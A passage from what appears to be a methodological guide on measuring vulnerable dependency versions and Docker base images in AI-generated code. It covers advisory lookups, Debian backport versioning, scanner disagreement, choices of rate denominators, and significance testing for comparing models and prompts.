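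The pipeline should query by name alone when the registry no longer has the name, because there is no version to look up. It should do the same for npm's security placeholders, because a placeholder has its own version number, and a record that lists only the malicious releases will not include it. These name-only queries would find names like the 23 in Churilov's study that had a history of malware.

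Results for malicious packages need their own column. If they were added to the vulnerability rate, the rate wouldn't distinguish a model that suggests an old release of `requests` from one that suggests an attacker's package. A group that contains both a GitHub malware advisory and a MAL record for the same package counts once.

### When nothing matches

An empty result means only that no record in the database covers that name and version. Perhaps nobody has looked for flaws in the package, or a researcher has reported one privately and the maintainers are still working on it. An advisory may be unreviewed, or OSV may have rejected the record. A record that ends with `last_affected` may exclude a later release that still has the flaw. Mistakes in the pipeline, such as a wrong package name or an ignored page token, also produce empty results.

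The pipeline can at least separate the stronger results from the weaker ones:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Match | At least one current record covers the version |
| Outside known ranges | The package has records, but none covers this version |
| No records | No database has a record for the package |
| Not checked | There was no usable version, or the lookup failed |

"Outside known ranges" is a better sign than "no records", because somebody has examined the package and published what they found. "No records" is common for small packages and is weak evidence of their quality. A model that often declares obscure packages could have a low vulnerability rate for this reason alone. Reporting the share of "no records" results for each model would show where this might be happening.

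Every run should also include a few versions with known flaws. If requests 2.31.0 comes back clean, something is wrong with the lookup.

### Reconstructing an earlier date

The number of known vulnerabilities in a version can grow over time. A lookup of requests 2.31.0 would have found none of the three vulnerabilities in the table above on 1 May 2024, one on 1 June 2024, two on 1 March 2026 and all three on 1 April 2026. A study with a past snapshot date must leave out vulnerabilities that became public after that date.

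The simple method is to keep records with a `published` date on or before the snapshot date, including any that the database withdrew after that date. It works best on merged groups of records, using the earliest `published` date in each group. Used alone, PYSEC-2026-1872 would date the June 2025 flaw thirteen months too late. The year in a CVE number can also differ from the year the flaw became public, as with CVE-2024-47081, which became public in 2025.

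An advisory's publication date doesn't always show when a lookup could first have found it. PYSEC-2026-2275 is dated March 2026, but its number is higher than that of PYSEC-2026-1872, which is dated July. If the database assigns numbers in order, the March date belongs to the CVE, and the PYSEC record appeared in July or later. GitHub's advisories give the time of review in the `github_reviewed_at` field. For an advisory that started as unreviewed, that time is a better estimate than the publication date of when a package lookup could first find it.

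Ranges may also have changed since the snapshot date, and the current record doesn't include the old ones. The `modified` field gives only the date of the latest change to the record. OSV updates it even when the only difference is a new alias, so a recent date doesn't mean that the range has changed.

The databases' Git histories solve most of this. GitHub and the PyPI database both keep their records in public repositories, so a researcher can return a full copy to its state on the snapshot date:

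```
cd advisory-database
git checkout $(git rev-list -1 --first-parent \
    --before=2026-03-01T00:00:00Z main)
```

The pipeline then builds its local index from these files. They lack the changes that OSV makes on import, so the pipeline has to apply the version ranges and rebuild the alias groups itself. A result that differs from a lookup by publication date points to a record that was added late or edited. The NVD keeps a change history for each CVE, which can show whether a score or product list was already there on the snapshot date.

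## Checking Dockerfile base images

The Dockerfile line `FROM python:3.9-slim` in the constructed web-service answer needs a different kind of lookup, because an image contains many pieces of software, each with its own version. Ecosyste.ms' *uisautomation/python : 3.14-slim* lists 95 components in one small Python image, mostly Debian Linux packages such as bash and apt. Python images also contain a Python interpreter and sometimes a few Python packages. For example, an official test image of Python 3.13 came with pip, setuptools and wheel, according to Ecosyste.ms.

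The text after the colon in a base image reference is a tag, not a version number. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz describe a tag as a label that can move from one image to another (*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, 2026). Only the digest, a SHA-256 hash of the content, permanently identifies one image. Advisories cover packages rather than tags, so the pipeline has to find the image, list its packages and look them up in the advisories.

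### From the FROM line to a list of packages

Once the extractor has filled in build arguments and removed stage names, the pipeline completes the image reference with Docker's defaults for any missing part: the registry `docker.io` (Docker Hub), the namespace `library` for official images, and the tag `latest`. The Docker code that applies these defaults is public, for example in a copy hosted by NetApp.

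| Written in the Dockerfile | Complete reference |
|---|---|
| `python` | `docker.io/library/python:latest` |
| `python:3.9-slim` | `docker.io/library/python:3.9-slim` |
| `owner/tool:1.2` | `docker.io/owner/tool:1.2` |
| `ghcr.io/owner/tool:1.2` | unchanged |
| `python@sha256:DIGEST` | `docker.io/library/python@sha256:DIGEST` |

Other software may use different defaults. The Docker version in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2 contacted Red Hat's registry by default, according to Red Hat's *Image-naming conventions*. A study should therefore state that it follows Docker's own rules.

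The next step is to resolve the tag to a digest. A tag usually points to a list of images, one for each platform (operating system and processor type), and each has its own digest. The pipeline should use the same platform as for resolving packages, normally linux/amd64. These commands find the digest, list the packages and match them:

```
crane digest --platform linux/amd64 python:3.9-slim
syft python@sha256:DIGEST -o json > inventory.json
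grype sbom:inventory.json
```

An image's digest changes whenever its contents change, so the pipeline needs to list the packages only once per digest. It can then match the stored list against advisories from any date.

A scanner builds its list of the software in an image from several sources. Debian keeps a database of installed packages inside the image, and Python packages leave metadata in their install folders. The official Python images compile the interpreter from source, so Debian's database doesn't include it and the scanner has to recognise the program itself.

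Scanners cannot always list an image's packages. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) compared old and rebuilt versions of 1,116 images and could not list the packages for 20 of them. Some projects strip out the package records to save space, and some scans ran past the 25-minute limit. The pipeline should label such images "not checked".

### Distribution advisories and backported fixes

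OSV can look up Debian packages if the query gives the Debian release and the source package:

```
{"package": {"ecosystem": "Debian:13", "name": "openssl"},
 "version": "3.5.1-1+deb13u1"}
```

One source package can produce several installed packages. For example, libc6 and libc-bin both come from glibc, the C library that most programs on Debian use. A flaw in glibc should count once per image, even if a scanner reports it for both packages.

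Debian's security team usually fixes a flaw by backporting, which means adding the fix to the version already shipped instead of moving to a newer release. Debian says it does this because users rely on a stable release behaving the same way. The upstream version number, assigned by the software's developers, stays the same, and only Debian's suffix changes.

OpenSSL's developers list versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f of the encryption library as vulnerable to the 2014 Heartbleed flaw and 1.0.1g as repaired. Debian 7, however, fixed the flaw in its package 1.0.1e-2+deb7u5, according to Stella Ops' *Building a Golden Set for Patch Validation* (2025). A pipeline that drops the suffix "-2+deb7u5" looks up 1.0.1e and wrongly reports the repaired package as vulnerable.

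The same problem affects current Python images. According to Snyk, a security company, the `python:3-slim` image contained glibc 2.41-12 in October 2025. Debian later fixed CVE-2026-0861 in 2.41-12+deb13u2. Both packages have the upstream version 2.41, so a lookup that uses only this number will either flag the fixed package or miss the vulnerable one.

The pipeline therefore has to compare full Debian versions under Debian's ordering rules, for instance with `dpkg --compare-versions`. Under these rules, 3.5.6-1~deb13u2 comes before 3.5.6-1 because a tilde sorts before everything else, even the end of the string.

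The interpreter in an official Python image is an exception because it doesn't come from Debian, so the upstream version is the one to check. An image can also contain two Pythons. A scan report published by Dify, which makes a platform for AI applications, lists both Debian's python3.13 package at 3.13.5-2 and a separate Python 3.12.13. Each should be checked against the advisories for its own source.

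Debian doesn't publish a security advisory for every CVE, but its tracker gives a status for each CVE in each release. The tracker lists one Python flaw, CVE-2026-114583, as fixed in the development version but "vulnerable (no DSA)" in Debian 13, meaning Debian has issued no advisory for it. A pipeline that reads only the advisories would miss this flaw. Debian also doesn't assign CVSS scores, so a pipeline has to get severities from another source, such as the NVD.

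A long list of findings in an up-to-date image may include both false alarms and real flaws that Debian hasn't fixed. In the Debian mailing list thread *Debian 12 security issue* (2025), a user reported 139 findings in a fully updated image, two of them Critical. The reply pointed out that a scanner that checks only version numbers can't tell whether Debian has fixed a flaw. The total doesn't show how many of the 139 were false alarms.

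### Which month's image to check

Python 3.9 came out in October 2020. In June 2026, `python:3.9-slim` contained Debian 13, which was released in August 2025, so the tag must once have pointed to an image with an older Debian release.

Tags with a full version number can also be reassigned to a different image, because maintainers may rebuild an image to include new Debian packages. *CVE Scan for python:3.12.13-slim*, from the container hosting company Sliplane, listed 34 findings in mid-April 2026 and 32 in a version published two days later. Either the image or the advisory data had changed. Recording the image's digest with each scan would show whether the image had changed.

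Suppose again that the model gave the constructed answer on 1 September 2025 and the snapshot date is 1 March 2026. There are three sensible ways to score the image:

| Image | Advisories | Whose situation it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Someone who built it at once |
| 1 September 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Someone who built it at once and never rebuilt it |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 | Someone who builds the old answer on the snapshot date |

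The first is the fairest test of the model's choice, and the third shows how well the answer has aged. For unpinned packages, checking releases against advisories from the same day usually finds few matches. Images may have many, because Debian leaves some flaws unfixed and maintainers eventually stop rebuilding old tags.

Scoring the September image requires its digest, because once a tag has moved it no longer points to the old image, though the registry may still keep that image. Malka and colleagues found the digests of 3,620 images from 2023 in build logs but could download only 1,541 of them (43%). Most of these images were probably projects' own, which owners often delete, so official base images may be more likely to remain available. Of the study's 1,462 failed rebuilds, only 43 failed because a base image was missing.

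If nobody saved the digest, old build logs may contain it. The maintainers of Docker's official images have also recorded digests in a public repository called repo-info, whose Git history may cover the right month.

Rebuilding an image from its Dockerfile does not reliably reproduce the original package versions. When Malka and colleagues rebuilt images less than two years later, in half of the cases at least 22.6% of the packages had a different version. Only 70 of 1,096 rebuilt images had the same package versions as the originals. The pipeline should therefore resolve every tag on the day the code is generated and save the digest and package list.

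### Missing tags, missing images and expired support

A base image with no tag is like a package with no version, except that Docker defaults to `latest`. The pipeline can check the `latest` image but should record that the model did not choose that tag.

| What the model wrote | Label | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A digest | Fixed | That image |
| `python:3.9-slim` | Movable tag | The image on the chosen date |
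| `python:latest` | Latest, written | The image on the chosen date |
| `python` | Latest, by default | The image on the chosen date |
| A tag that the repository lacks | Missing tag | Nothing |
| A repository that the registry won't show | Missing or private | Nothing |

Docker Hub returns the same error for private and nonexistent repositories, so the last row can't be split further. A missing tag may have existed when the model wrote it, which is another reason to check on the day of generation. As with package versions that don't exist, the pipeline should not repair a missing tag in the main result.

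An invented image name is a security risk only if someone else can register it. A one-word name, as in `FROM INVENTED-NAME`, resolves to the `library` namespace, which Docker controls. A two-part name could resolve to an account that anyone can open. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often models invent image names. *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It reports 191 pairs of Docker Hub image names that differ by a single edit, but did not establish whether anyone had chosen them to deceive.

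**Expired support.** A Debian-based Python image can go out of support when either its Debian release or its Python version does. Debian's security team supports each release for three years, and the Python project supports each version for about five. Python 3.9 lost upstream support on 31 October 2025, according to Heroku's *Python 3.9 is no longer supported* (2026), so the image `python:3.9-slim` combines an unsupported interpreter with a supported Debian release.

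Old fixed tags can point to images with many known vulnerabilities. Snyk found 182 in `python:3.10.0a5-slim`, an early test version of Python 3.10 on Debian 10, and some had no fix available for Debian 10.

The pipeline should record both support dates next to the findings, because an image can have few findings even after support has expired. In late 2025, Snyk's *python Official Docker Image* showed only two findings for `python:3.9-alpine`, both Low. This image uses Alpine, a much smaller Linux distribution, and had 38 packages. However, the Python project would release no more security fixes for its interpreter.

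### Scanning python:3.9-slim

Sliplane's *CVE Scan for python:3.9-slim*, made with Docker's own scanner, Docker Scout, shows what happened to the constructed answer's base image. By mid-June 2026 it had 83 known vulnerabilities. Sliplane also scanned two related images that month, in *CVE Scan for python:3.9*, and *CVE Scan for python:slim-trixie* ("trixie" is the name of Debian 13):

| Image | Findings | Critical | High |
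|---|---|---|---|
| `python:3.9` | 472 | 5 | 83 |
| `python:3.9-slim` | 83 | 0 | 18 |
| `python:slim-trixie` | 29 | 0 | 2 |

The first ten findings listed for `python:3.9-slim` are all rated High and are all in Debian packages, seven in OpenSSL and three in glibc. Seven of the ten have CVE numbers from 2026, so a lookup in September 2025 could not have returned them.

Debian had fixed all ten by the time of the scan. The image still had OpenSSL 3.5.1-1+deb13u1, although Debian 13 had since received fixes in packages based on 3.5.4, 3.5.5 and 3.5.6. The maintainers seem to have stopped rebuilding the image after Python 3.9 lost support, which probably explains most of the gap between its 83 findings and the 29 for `python:slim-trixie`.

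A scanner could also flag the image's Python packages. For example, Docker Scout flagged wheel 0.45.1 in Dify's image for a flaw fixed in 0.46.2. These findings belong in a separate column from the Debian ones because the user fixes them by updating a Python package. Sliplane's ten rows don't show how many of the 83 findings were in Python packages. Kapelinski and colleagues scanned 52,895 widely used images and found that 76.9% of the High and Critical findings were in operating-system packages and 21.7% were in language packages.

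The full `python:3.9` image has many more findings mainly because it includes more software. Its first Critical finding is in LibRaw, a library for reading raw camera files, which most web services would never use.

### Why image findings need their own table

By June 2026, the line `requests==2.31.0` in the constructed answer matched three vulnerabilities. The base image adds 83, so the `FROM` line accounts for 97% of the total of 86. Changing the base image to `python:slim-trixie` would remove a net 54 findings, while upgrading requests would remove only three. A combined total would therefore hardly show whether a model chooses safe packages.

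A yes-or-no measure has a similar problem. Kapelinski and colleagues found at least one known vulnerability in 96.3% of the images they scanned, and a Critical one in 93.4%. If nearly every image has a known vulnerability, the combined rate mostly depends on how often a model includes a Dockerfile.

Suppose two models each declare a vulnerable package in 30% of answers. The first includes a Dockerfile in 80% of its answers and the second in 20%, independently of the packages. If every base image matches a known vulnerability, 86% of the first model's answers and 44% of the second's will have a vulnerable package or base image, although the models choose packages equally well.

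More informative figures for images are the share with a missing tag, the share past end of support, and the number of High or Critical findings that already have a fix. The last excludes flaws that the model could not have avoided by choosing a newer build of the same Debian release. For instance, to-be-continuous' *Trivy Image Scan* (2025) of `python:3-slim` lists a Low-rated apt flaw from 2011 that has no available fix.

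The Dockerfile may also patch the base image during the build. A line such as `RUN apt-get update && apt-get upgrade -y` would install Debian's fixes for the ten OpenSSL and glibc flaws. The pipeline should label Dockerfiles that contain such a line, or build a sample of them and scan the results, because scanning only the base image overstates how many vulnerabilities remain in the image the user builds.

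### Disagreement between container scanners

Kapelinski and colleagues ran three vulnerability scanners, Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner, on every image. The scanners found 80.7 million distinct combinations of image, package and vulnerability. Only 2.7% of these were reported by all three scanners, and 66.8% were reported by just one. No single scanner found more than 66.9% of the total.

Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies of it were trying to use the same cache at once. These failures can explain only a small part of the disagreement. If the findings were spread evenly across images, excluding the failed images would raise the three-way overlap from 2.7% to about 3.4%. Giving each copy its own cache folder should avoid most of these failures.

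Differences in naming probably matter more. The comparison treats two reports as the same only if they agree on both the vulnerability and the package. However, *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) found that scanners may report the same flaw under different identifiers. Scanners may also differ in whether they name the source package or the installed one, so the true overlap is probably higher than 2.7%.

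Differences in how scanners name vulnerabilities explain only part of their disagreement. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) compared seven scanners and found that Trivy and Grype were the closest pair, with 69.4% similarity. Limiting the comparison to vulnerabilities with CVE numbers raised this only to 76%.

A study should use one scanner and one saved copy of its database for every model, then run a second scanner on each distinct image digest. Many answers will share a base image, which keeps the number of extra scans manageable. If the two scanners rank the models differently, the study can't support a ranking by image vulnerabilities.

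### Evidence on Dockerfiles written by models

There is little evidence on which base images models choose. The largest relevant test is *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), from the security consultancy IOActive. Flood gave 730 programming prompts to 27 models and coding tools and checked the answers with automated rules, which rated 70.2% of the 810 container-security answers as vulnerable.

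That figure provides little evidence about base images. The rules look for insecure patterns in the generated text, and Flood does not describe scanning the images named in that text. The container category has 810 answers from 27 systems, or 30 prompts per system. Only 15 prompts asked for a Dockerfile, so at least half of the category must cover other kinds of files.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of research on AI-written software, lists unpinned base images among the common weaknesses in generated Dockerfiles. It attributes these weaknesses to patterns that models learn from public repositories. It notes that most evaluations test models on repairing configuration files that people wrote, not on writing new ones.

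Research on coding agents has mainly examined whether the container builds. *DockSmith* (2026) describes an agent trained to write Dockerfiles and lists errors such as choosing the wrong base image and relying on movable tags. These categories are useful for a security study, but the project's goal was a working build rather than an image with few known vulnerabilities.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied 26,999 proposed code changes from mid-2025, most of them by AI agents. About 4.5% of the agents' changes altered both the application and its deployment files, such as Dockerfiles. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of these were merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. The study did not measure which base images the agents chose, but researchers could extract the FROM lines from the same changes and scan the images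 they name.

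## Turning matches into rates and comparing models or prompts

After the lookup, the pipeline has a result for every dependency. Turning these results into a rate requires choosing what to count and what to divide by, so two studies of the same outputs can publish different percentages.

### Three rates and their denominators

Wang and colleagues count by mention, which they call a library use. Their main vulnerability rates, in words, are:

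```
vulnerable share = vulnerable uses / uses with a valid version
exposure         = tasks with a vulnerable use / all tasks
severe share     = vulnerable uses rated High or Critical
                   / all vulnerable uses
```

A version is valid if PyPI has it, whether the model wrote it or the researchers assigned it as a fallback. An answer is exposed if it includes at least one vulnerable version. Exposure is closest to what a developer experiences, since one vulnerable package is enough to affect a program, but it rises with the number of packages. If each version has an independent 30% chance of being vulnerable, about 30% of answers with one package will be exposed, compared with 66% of answers with three.

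PinTrace has one output per task, so the share of exposed outputs equals the share of tasks with an exposed output. A study with several outputs per task has to distinguish them. If each output independently has a 30% chance of being exposed, about 83% of tasks will have at least one exposed output after five outputs. The share of exposed outputs is the better main figure because it doesn't grow with the number of outputs per task.

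A constructed example shows how the denominators change. A model receives 1,000 tasks and refuses 100. Its other answers contain 2,000 library uses: 1,200 with a valid written version, 200 with a version that does not exist, and 600 with no version. The lookup flags 360 of the valid versions, across 300 tasks, and 240 of the 360 are High or Critical. If the pipeline assigns fallback versions, it flags another 60 uses, 20 of them High or Critical, and 40 more tasks become exposed.

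| Treatment | Vulnerable share | Exposure | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, valid versions; all tasks | 360/1,200 = 30.0% | 300/1,000 = 30.0% | 240/360 = 66.7% |
| Leave out refusals | No change | 300/900 = 33.3% | No change |
| Add nonexistent versions to the denominator | 360/1,400 = 25.7% | No change | No change |
| Include fallback versions | 420/1,800 = 23.3% | 340/1,000 = 34.0% | 260/420 = 61.9% |

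Including fallback versions lowers the vulnerable share here because they are vulnerable less often than the written versions. It also raises exposure, because checking more packages can add exposed tasks but cannot remove any. A study could truthfully report either change as the effect of its fallback rule.

Publishing the numerator and denominator of every rate lets readers check the division. For example, PinTrace reports a rate of 21.96% for GPT-5.4 under the manifest prompt, but it counts 427 vulnerable uses out of 2,728, nearly all with valid versions. The paper's formula gives about 16% for those counts. A rate of 21.96% would need a denominator of about 1,944.

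Counting every import line also gives extra weight to packages imported on several lines, as Django often is in a Django program. Counting each package once per output avoids this. The ten models' vulnerable uses under the comment prompt add up to 9,156, but the paper's analysis of shared vulnerable versions covers 6,378, possibly because it counts each package once per output.

### Exposure in PinTrace

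Under the comment prompt, between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks had at least one version with a known vulnerability. The paper's abstract describes this as a share of the tasks where models specified versions, but the denominator is all 1,000 tasks. The table gives exposure in percent. Its last two columns come from an experiment that added text to the comment prompt.

| Model | Import comments | requirements.txt | Comments, safety instruction | Comments, versions supplied |
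|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 28.1 | 44.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 54.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 30.6 | 51.9 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0 | 23.2 | 54.6 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7 | 35.6 | 54.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4 | 36.9 | 49.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7 | 36.9 | 50.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.1 | 30.6 | 50.2 | 19.1 |
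| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7 | 21.8 | 49.9 | 27.6 |

Qwen3-30B has the lowest exposure with import comments and the highest with a manifest. Its rank probably depends more on how often it gave a version under each prompt than on which versions it chose.

The ranking changes again if only working code counts. GPT-5.4 has the second-lowest exposure under the comment prompt, but 263 of its 462 exposed answers passed the study's compatibility check, the most of any model. MiniMax-M2.5 had 521 exposed answers, but only 76 passed. A model that writes installable code gives its users more vulnerable software than one whose code fails, so comparisons should report compatibility alongside exposure.

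**Severity.** Between 62.75% and 74.51% of the vulnerable versions under the comment prompt were rated High or Critical, compared with 28.90% of all PyPI records in OSV. The first figures count versions, while the second counts vulnerabilities. If a version takes the rating of its worst flaw, as seems likely, having more flaws makes it more likely to be rated High or Critical. With three flaws drawn at random from OSV, the chance is 64%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models prefer versions with especially serious flaws, but much of the gap could arise without such a preference.

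DeepSeek-V3.2's severe share under the manifest prompt is 12.09%, while the other nine models range from 65% to 79%. Someone should inspect the underlying records before attributing this difference to the model.

Wang and colleagues also found that, depending on the model, 72.27% to 91.37% of the distinct CVEs were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The paper reasonably calls the exposure avoidable in principle, but a public advisory may not have been in the training data, or may not have been linked there to a version number.

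The percentages count each CVE once, however many answers contain it, so they don't measure the share of exposed answers that a model could have avoided. In addition, six of the ten cutoff dates come from asking the models. Kimi-K2.5 gave April 2024, but its answers include 95 versions released after that date. Either it guessed plausible version numbers or its real cutoff is later, which would mean that more of the CVEs were public by then.

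### What a match leaves open

PinTrace's exposure figures include matches from fallback versions and come from tasks chosen to involve a library with at least one OSV record, so they don't generalize to all programming tasks.

A match also doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the flaw in this program. For that, the program must run the vulnerable code and an attacker must be able to influence it. Wang and colleagues did not trace how data moves through each program, so they describe their figure as an upper bound on exploitability. The figure can be an upper bound only for flaws that have an advisory.

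Many matches may involve a vulnerable function that the generated code never calls. Endor Labs' *When AI Imports Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) argues that this is true of most findings in applications, and that checking for such calls can shorten the list by up to 95%. Endor Labs sells this kind of analysis, and 95% is the best case, so PinTrace's results should not be reduced by that amount. A study could estimate its own reduction by drawing a few hundred matches at random, reading the advisories and checking whether the generated code uses the affected function. This check would take seconds for the helper function in requests that almost nobody calls directly.

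### A safety instruction and a list of versions

Wang and colleagues tested whether adding text to the comment prompt would reduce exposure. One addition, a plain-language instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs, changed exposure by between −2.2 and +4.3 percentage points. Exposure rose for four of the ten models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest change, from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the researchers repeated the experiment on BigCodeBench, the share of Claude's answers that passed the compatibility check rose from 16% to 38%, so the instruction may also have made Claude more likely to write versions that exist. That would give the lookup more versions to match. Comparing the number of nonexistent versions under the two prompts would test this.

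The other addition supplied a version for each library in the task: the newest release with no known CVE or, if there was none, the release with the fewest. Exposure fell to between 10.90% and 27.60%. Adding documentation of each library's functions made little further difference, with exposure between 11.6% and 26.6%.

The effect is large, but the researchers used the same OSV data to choose the supplied versions and to score the answers. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often a model copies a version it is given. The supplied versions would look worse against later advisories, as flask 3.1.2 did after its February 2026 advisory.

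Some exposure remained because 8.67% of the libraries had no clean release, and probably also because models added libraries that were not on the list. Wang and colleagues infer that models added libraries because every model's vulnerable share stayed above 8.67%. But 8.67% is a share of libraries, while each model's figure is a share of uses, so a few very common libraries with no clean release could push that figure well above 8.67% even if models added no libraries.

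### Why other published figures differ

The most quoted figure on AI and dependency versions is probably 27.76%, from Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). It is the share of recommended versions that did not exist, not a vulnerability rate. Sonatype, which sells dependency-management software, took the direct dependencies of 856 enterprise applications in Java, JavaScript, Python and .NET. For each package, it told GPT-5 the current version and asked which version to upgrade to. GPT-5 recommended 36,870 versions, of which 10,235 did not exist.

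The prompt asked for a specific version even if newer releases might exist beyond the model's knowledge. This invites guessing, and the model's stated confidence tracked the errors well:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 1.69% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 19.20% |
| Low | 12,048 | 47.38% |

An assistant that passed on only its confident answers would have had a far lower rate, but it would have answered fewer than 4% of the questions. The closest figure in PinTrace is that nearly 14% of the written versions do not exist, but its task did not ask for upgrades. Invented versions also differ from the invented package names that Churilov studied, because only the package's owner can publish the missing release.

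Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the test on newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6. The best of them invented about 6% of versions. Sonatype attributes the improvement to greater caution. The models advised keeping the current version for about 33% of packages, up from about 17%, and the study never counts that advice as an invention.

Caution accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. Without the "no change" answers, the invention rate still falls from about 33% of upgrade recommendations to about 9%. Sonatype is right that keeping a version can preserve a vulnerability, but by its own count 93% to 95% of the "no change" recommendations were for packages without a vulnerability.

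Its test of a small model is less informative. GPT-5 Nano with access to Sonatype's recommendation service invented 6.8% of versions, compared with 32.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 without it. The test used 397 packages chosen for their difficulty, including about 220 on which GPT-5 Nano had already failed. It also used Sonatype's own registry data to determine which versions were real. The result shows that looking up versions works better than generating them from memory, but the gap would not be the same size for ordinary packages.

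*State of Dependency Management 2025*, by Plate and Compagna of Endor Labs (2025), reports that 49% of the dependency versions imported by coding agents had known vulnerabilities and 34% did not exist. Both figures are the upper ends of ranges. *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*, an article in the trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive, gives 44% to 49% for vulnerable versions, depending on the model. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives 15.5% to 33.7% for nonexistent versions and explains that the test used three models in the coding tool Cursor, with and without extra tools.

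The 34% may mix missing packages with missing versions, because Plate and Compagna refer to versions missing from the registries, while Resilient Cyber calls the same result package hallucination. Endor Labs counts about one version in five as safe, which fits if 49% and 34% are shares of the same total. In that case, about 74% of the versions that exist were vulnerable, which is the figure to compare with PinTrace's vulnerable share of 33% to 46%. Endor Labs' 2026 article repeats the 49% without a new measurement, so it does not provide evidence about newer models.

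*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate in proposed changes to popular GitHub repositories. Coding agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of the dependencies they added or updated, and human developers did so in 1.64%. Removing or updating packages can also fix vulnerabilities. Agents fixed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while humans fixed 1,975 and introduced 659.

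Several choices make this rate lower than PinTrace's. Singla and colleagues counted only advisories that were public when the author proposed the change, and they included packages that have never had an advisory. They counted any manifest they could not parse as unchanged. Agents in a real repository may also be able to run an installer, unlike a model answering a single question.

| Source | Result | What it counts | Out of |
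|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 36.70–55.70% | Tasks with a vulnerable version | 1,000 tasks |
| Sonatype | 27.76% | Versions that do not exist | 36,870 upgrade recommendations |
| Plate and Compagna | Up to 49% | Vulnerable versions | Versions that Cursor suggested |
| Singla and colleagues | 2.46% | Vulnerable versions | 37,574 additions and updates |

All the models in these studies have newer successors. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but looked for flaws in the code that agents write, not in dependency versions. The study gave agents identical tasks in C and C++ projects and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. Secure solutions were 35.4 percentage points less common, on average, when that code was insecure.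 Agents may copy old dependency versions from a project in the same way, so a comparison should start every agent from the same files.

### Comparing two prompts on the same tasks

Suppose a researcher runs one model on the same 1,000 tasks under prompts A and B, and finds 460 exposed tasks with A and 500 with B. These constructed results break down as follows:

| | Exposed with B | Not exposed with B |
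|---|---|---|
| Exposed with A | 370 | 90 |
| Not exposed with A | 130 | 410 |

The 780 tasks with the same result under both prompts say nothing about which prompt is worse. The evidence is in the 220 discordant pairs, the tasks whose result changed. If the prompts had equal exposure, a changed task would be as likely to go one way as the other, giving about 110 each. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

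```
(130 - 90)^2 / (130 + 90) = 1,600 / 220 = 7.27
```

This statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about seven times in a thousand. The estimated difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 6.9. A test that treated the results as two separate groups of 1,000 tasks would give a p-value of about 0.07. Using the same tasks for both prompts therefore makes the experiment considerably more sensitive without requiring more tasks.

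Wang and colleagues published no significance tests, but the same formula shows when their differences would be significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 43 more exposed tasks with the safety instruction than without it, which is significant at p < 0.05 if fewer than about 480 tasks changed in either direction. GPT-5.4 had 22 fewer, which is significant only if no more than about 125 changed. The paper's tables don't include the numbers of changed tasks, but anyone with the stored outputs could count them.

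### Many comparisons

A p-value of 0.007 is good evidence if the researcher planned this one comparison in advance. It is weaker evidence if it is the lowest of 20 p-values, for example from testing two new prompts on each of ten models. If no prompt had any effect, 20 independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.007 or lower about 13% of the time.

Holm's method corrects for making 20 comparisons. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the second with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the smallest is 0.007, it exceeds 0.0025, so none of the comparisons counts as significant. The 4-point difference may still be real, so it makes sense to test that prompt again on new tasks.

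The number of tests should include every comparison the researcher looked at, even those dropped from the paper. Trying each combination of three fallback rules and two severity cutoffs on every comparison multiplies that number by six, even if the paper reports only the most striking result. Naming one main comparison, one rate and one fallback rule before generating any outputs avoids most of the problem.

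### Results that are not independent

McNemar's test treats the 1,000 tasks as independent, but many share a package. PinTrace has 88 tasks whose accepted answers use Django. If prompt B leads the model to specify an older Django release, dozens of tasks can change together because of that one choice.

Suppose that, in the constructed example, 38 of the Django tasks are exposed only with B and 4 only with A. Among the other 912 tasks, 92 are then exposed only with B and 86 only with A, which gives a McNemar statistic of 0.20 and a p-value of about 0.65. This would suggest a difference in Django version, with no sign of a general effect. A quick way to find such cases is to rerun the comparison without each of the most common packages in turn.

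A more formal method is to resample whole packages instead of single tasks:

```
assign each task to one main package
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw packages at random, with replacement
    collect all the tasks of the drawn packages
    record exposure with B minus exposure with A
report the middle 95% of the recorded differences
```

The interval will be wider than the ordinary one if a few packages dominate. A task with several packages could go in more than one group, so it is worth checking that assigning such tasks differently gives a similar interval.

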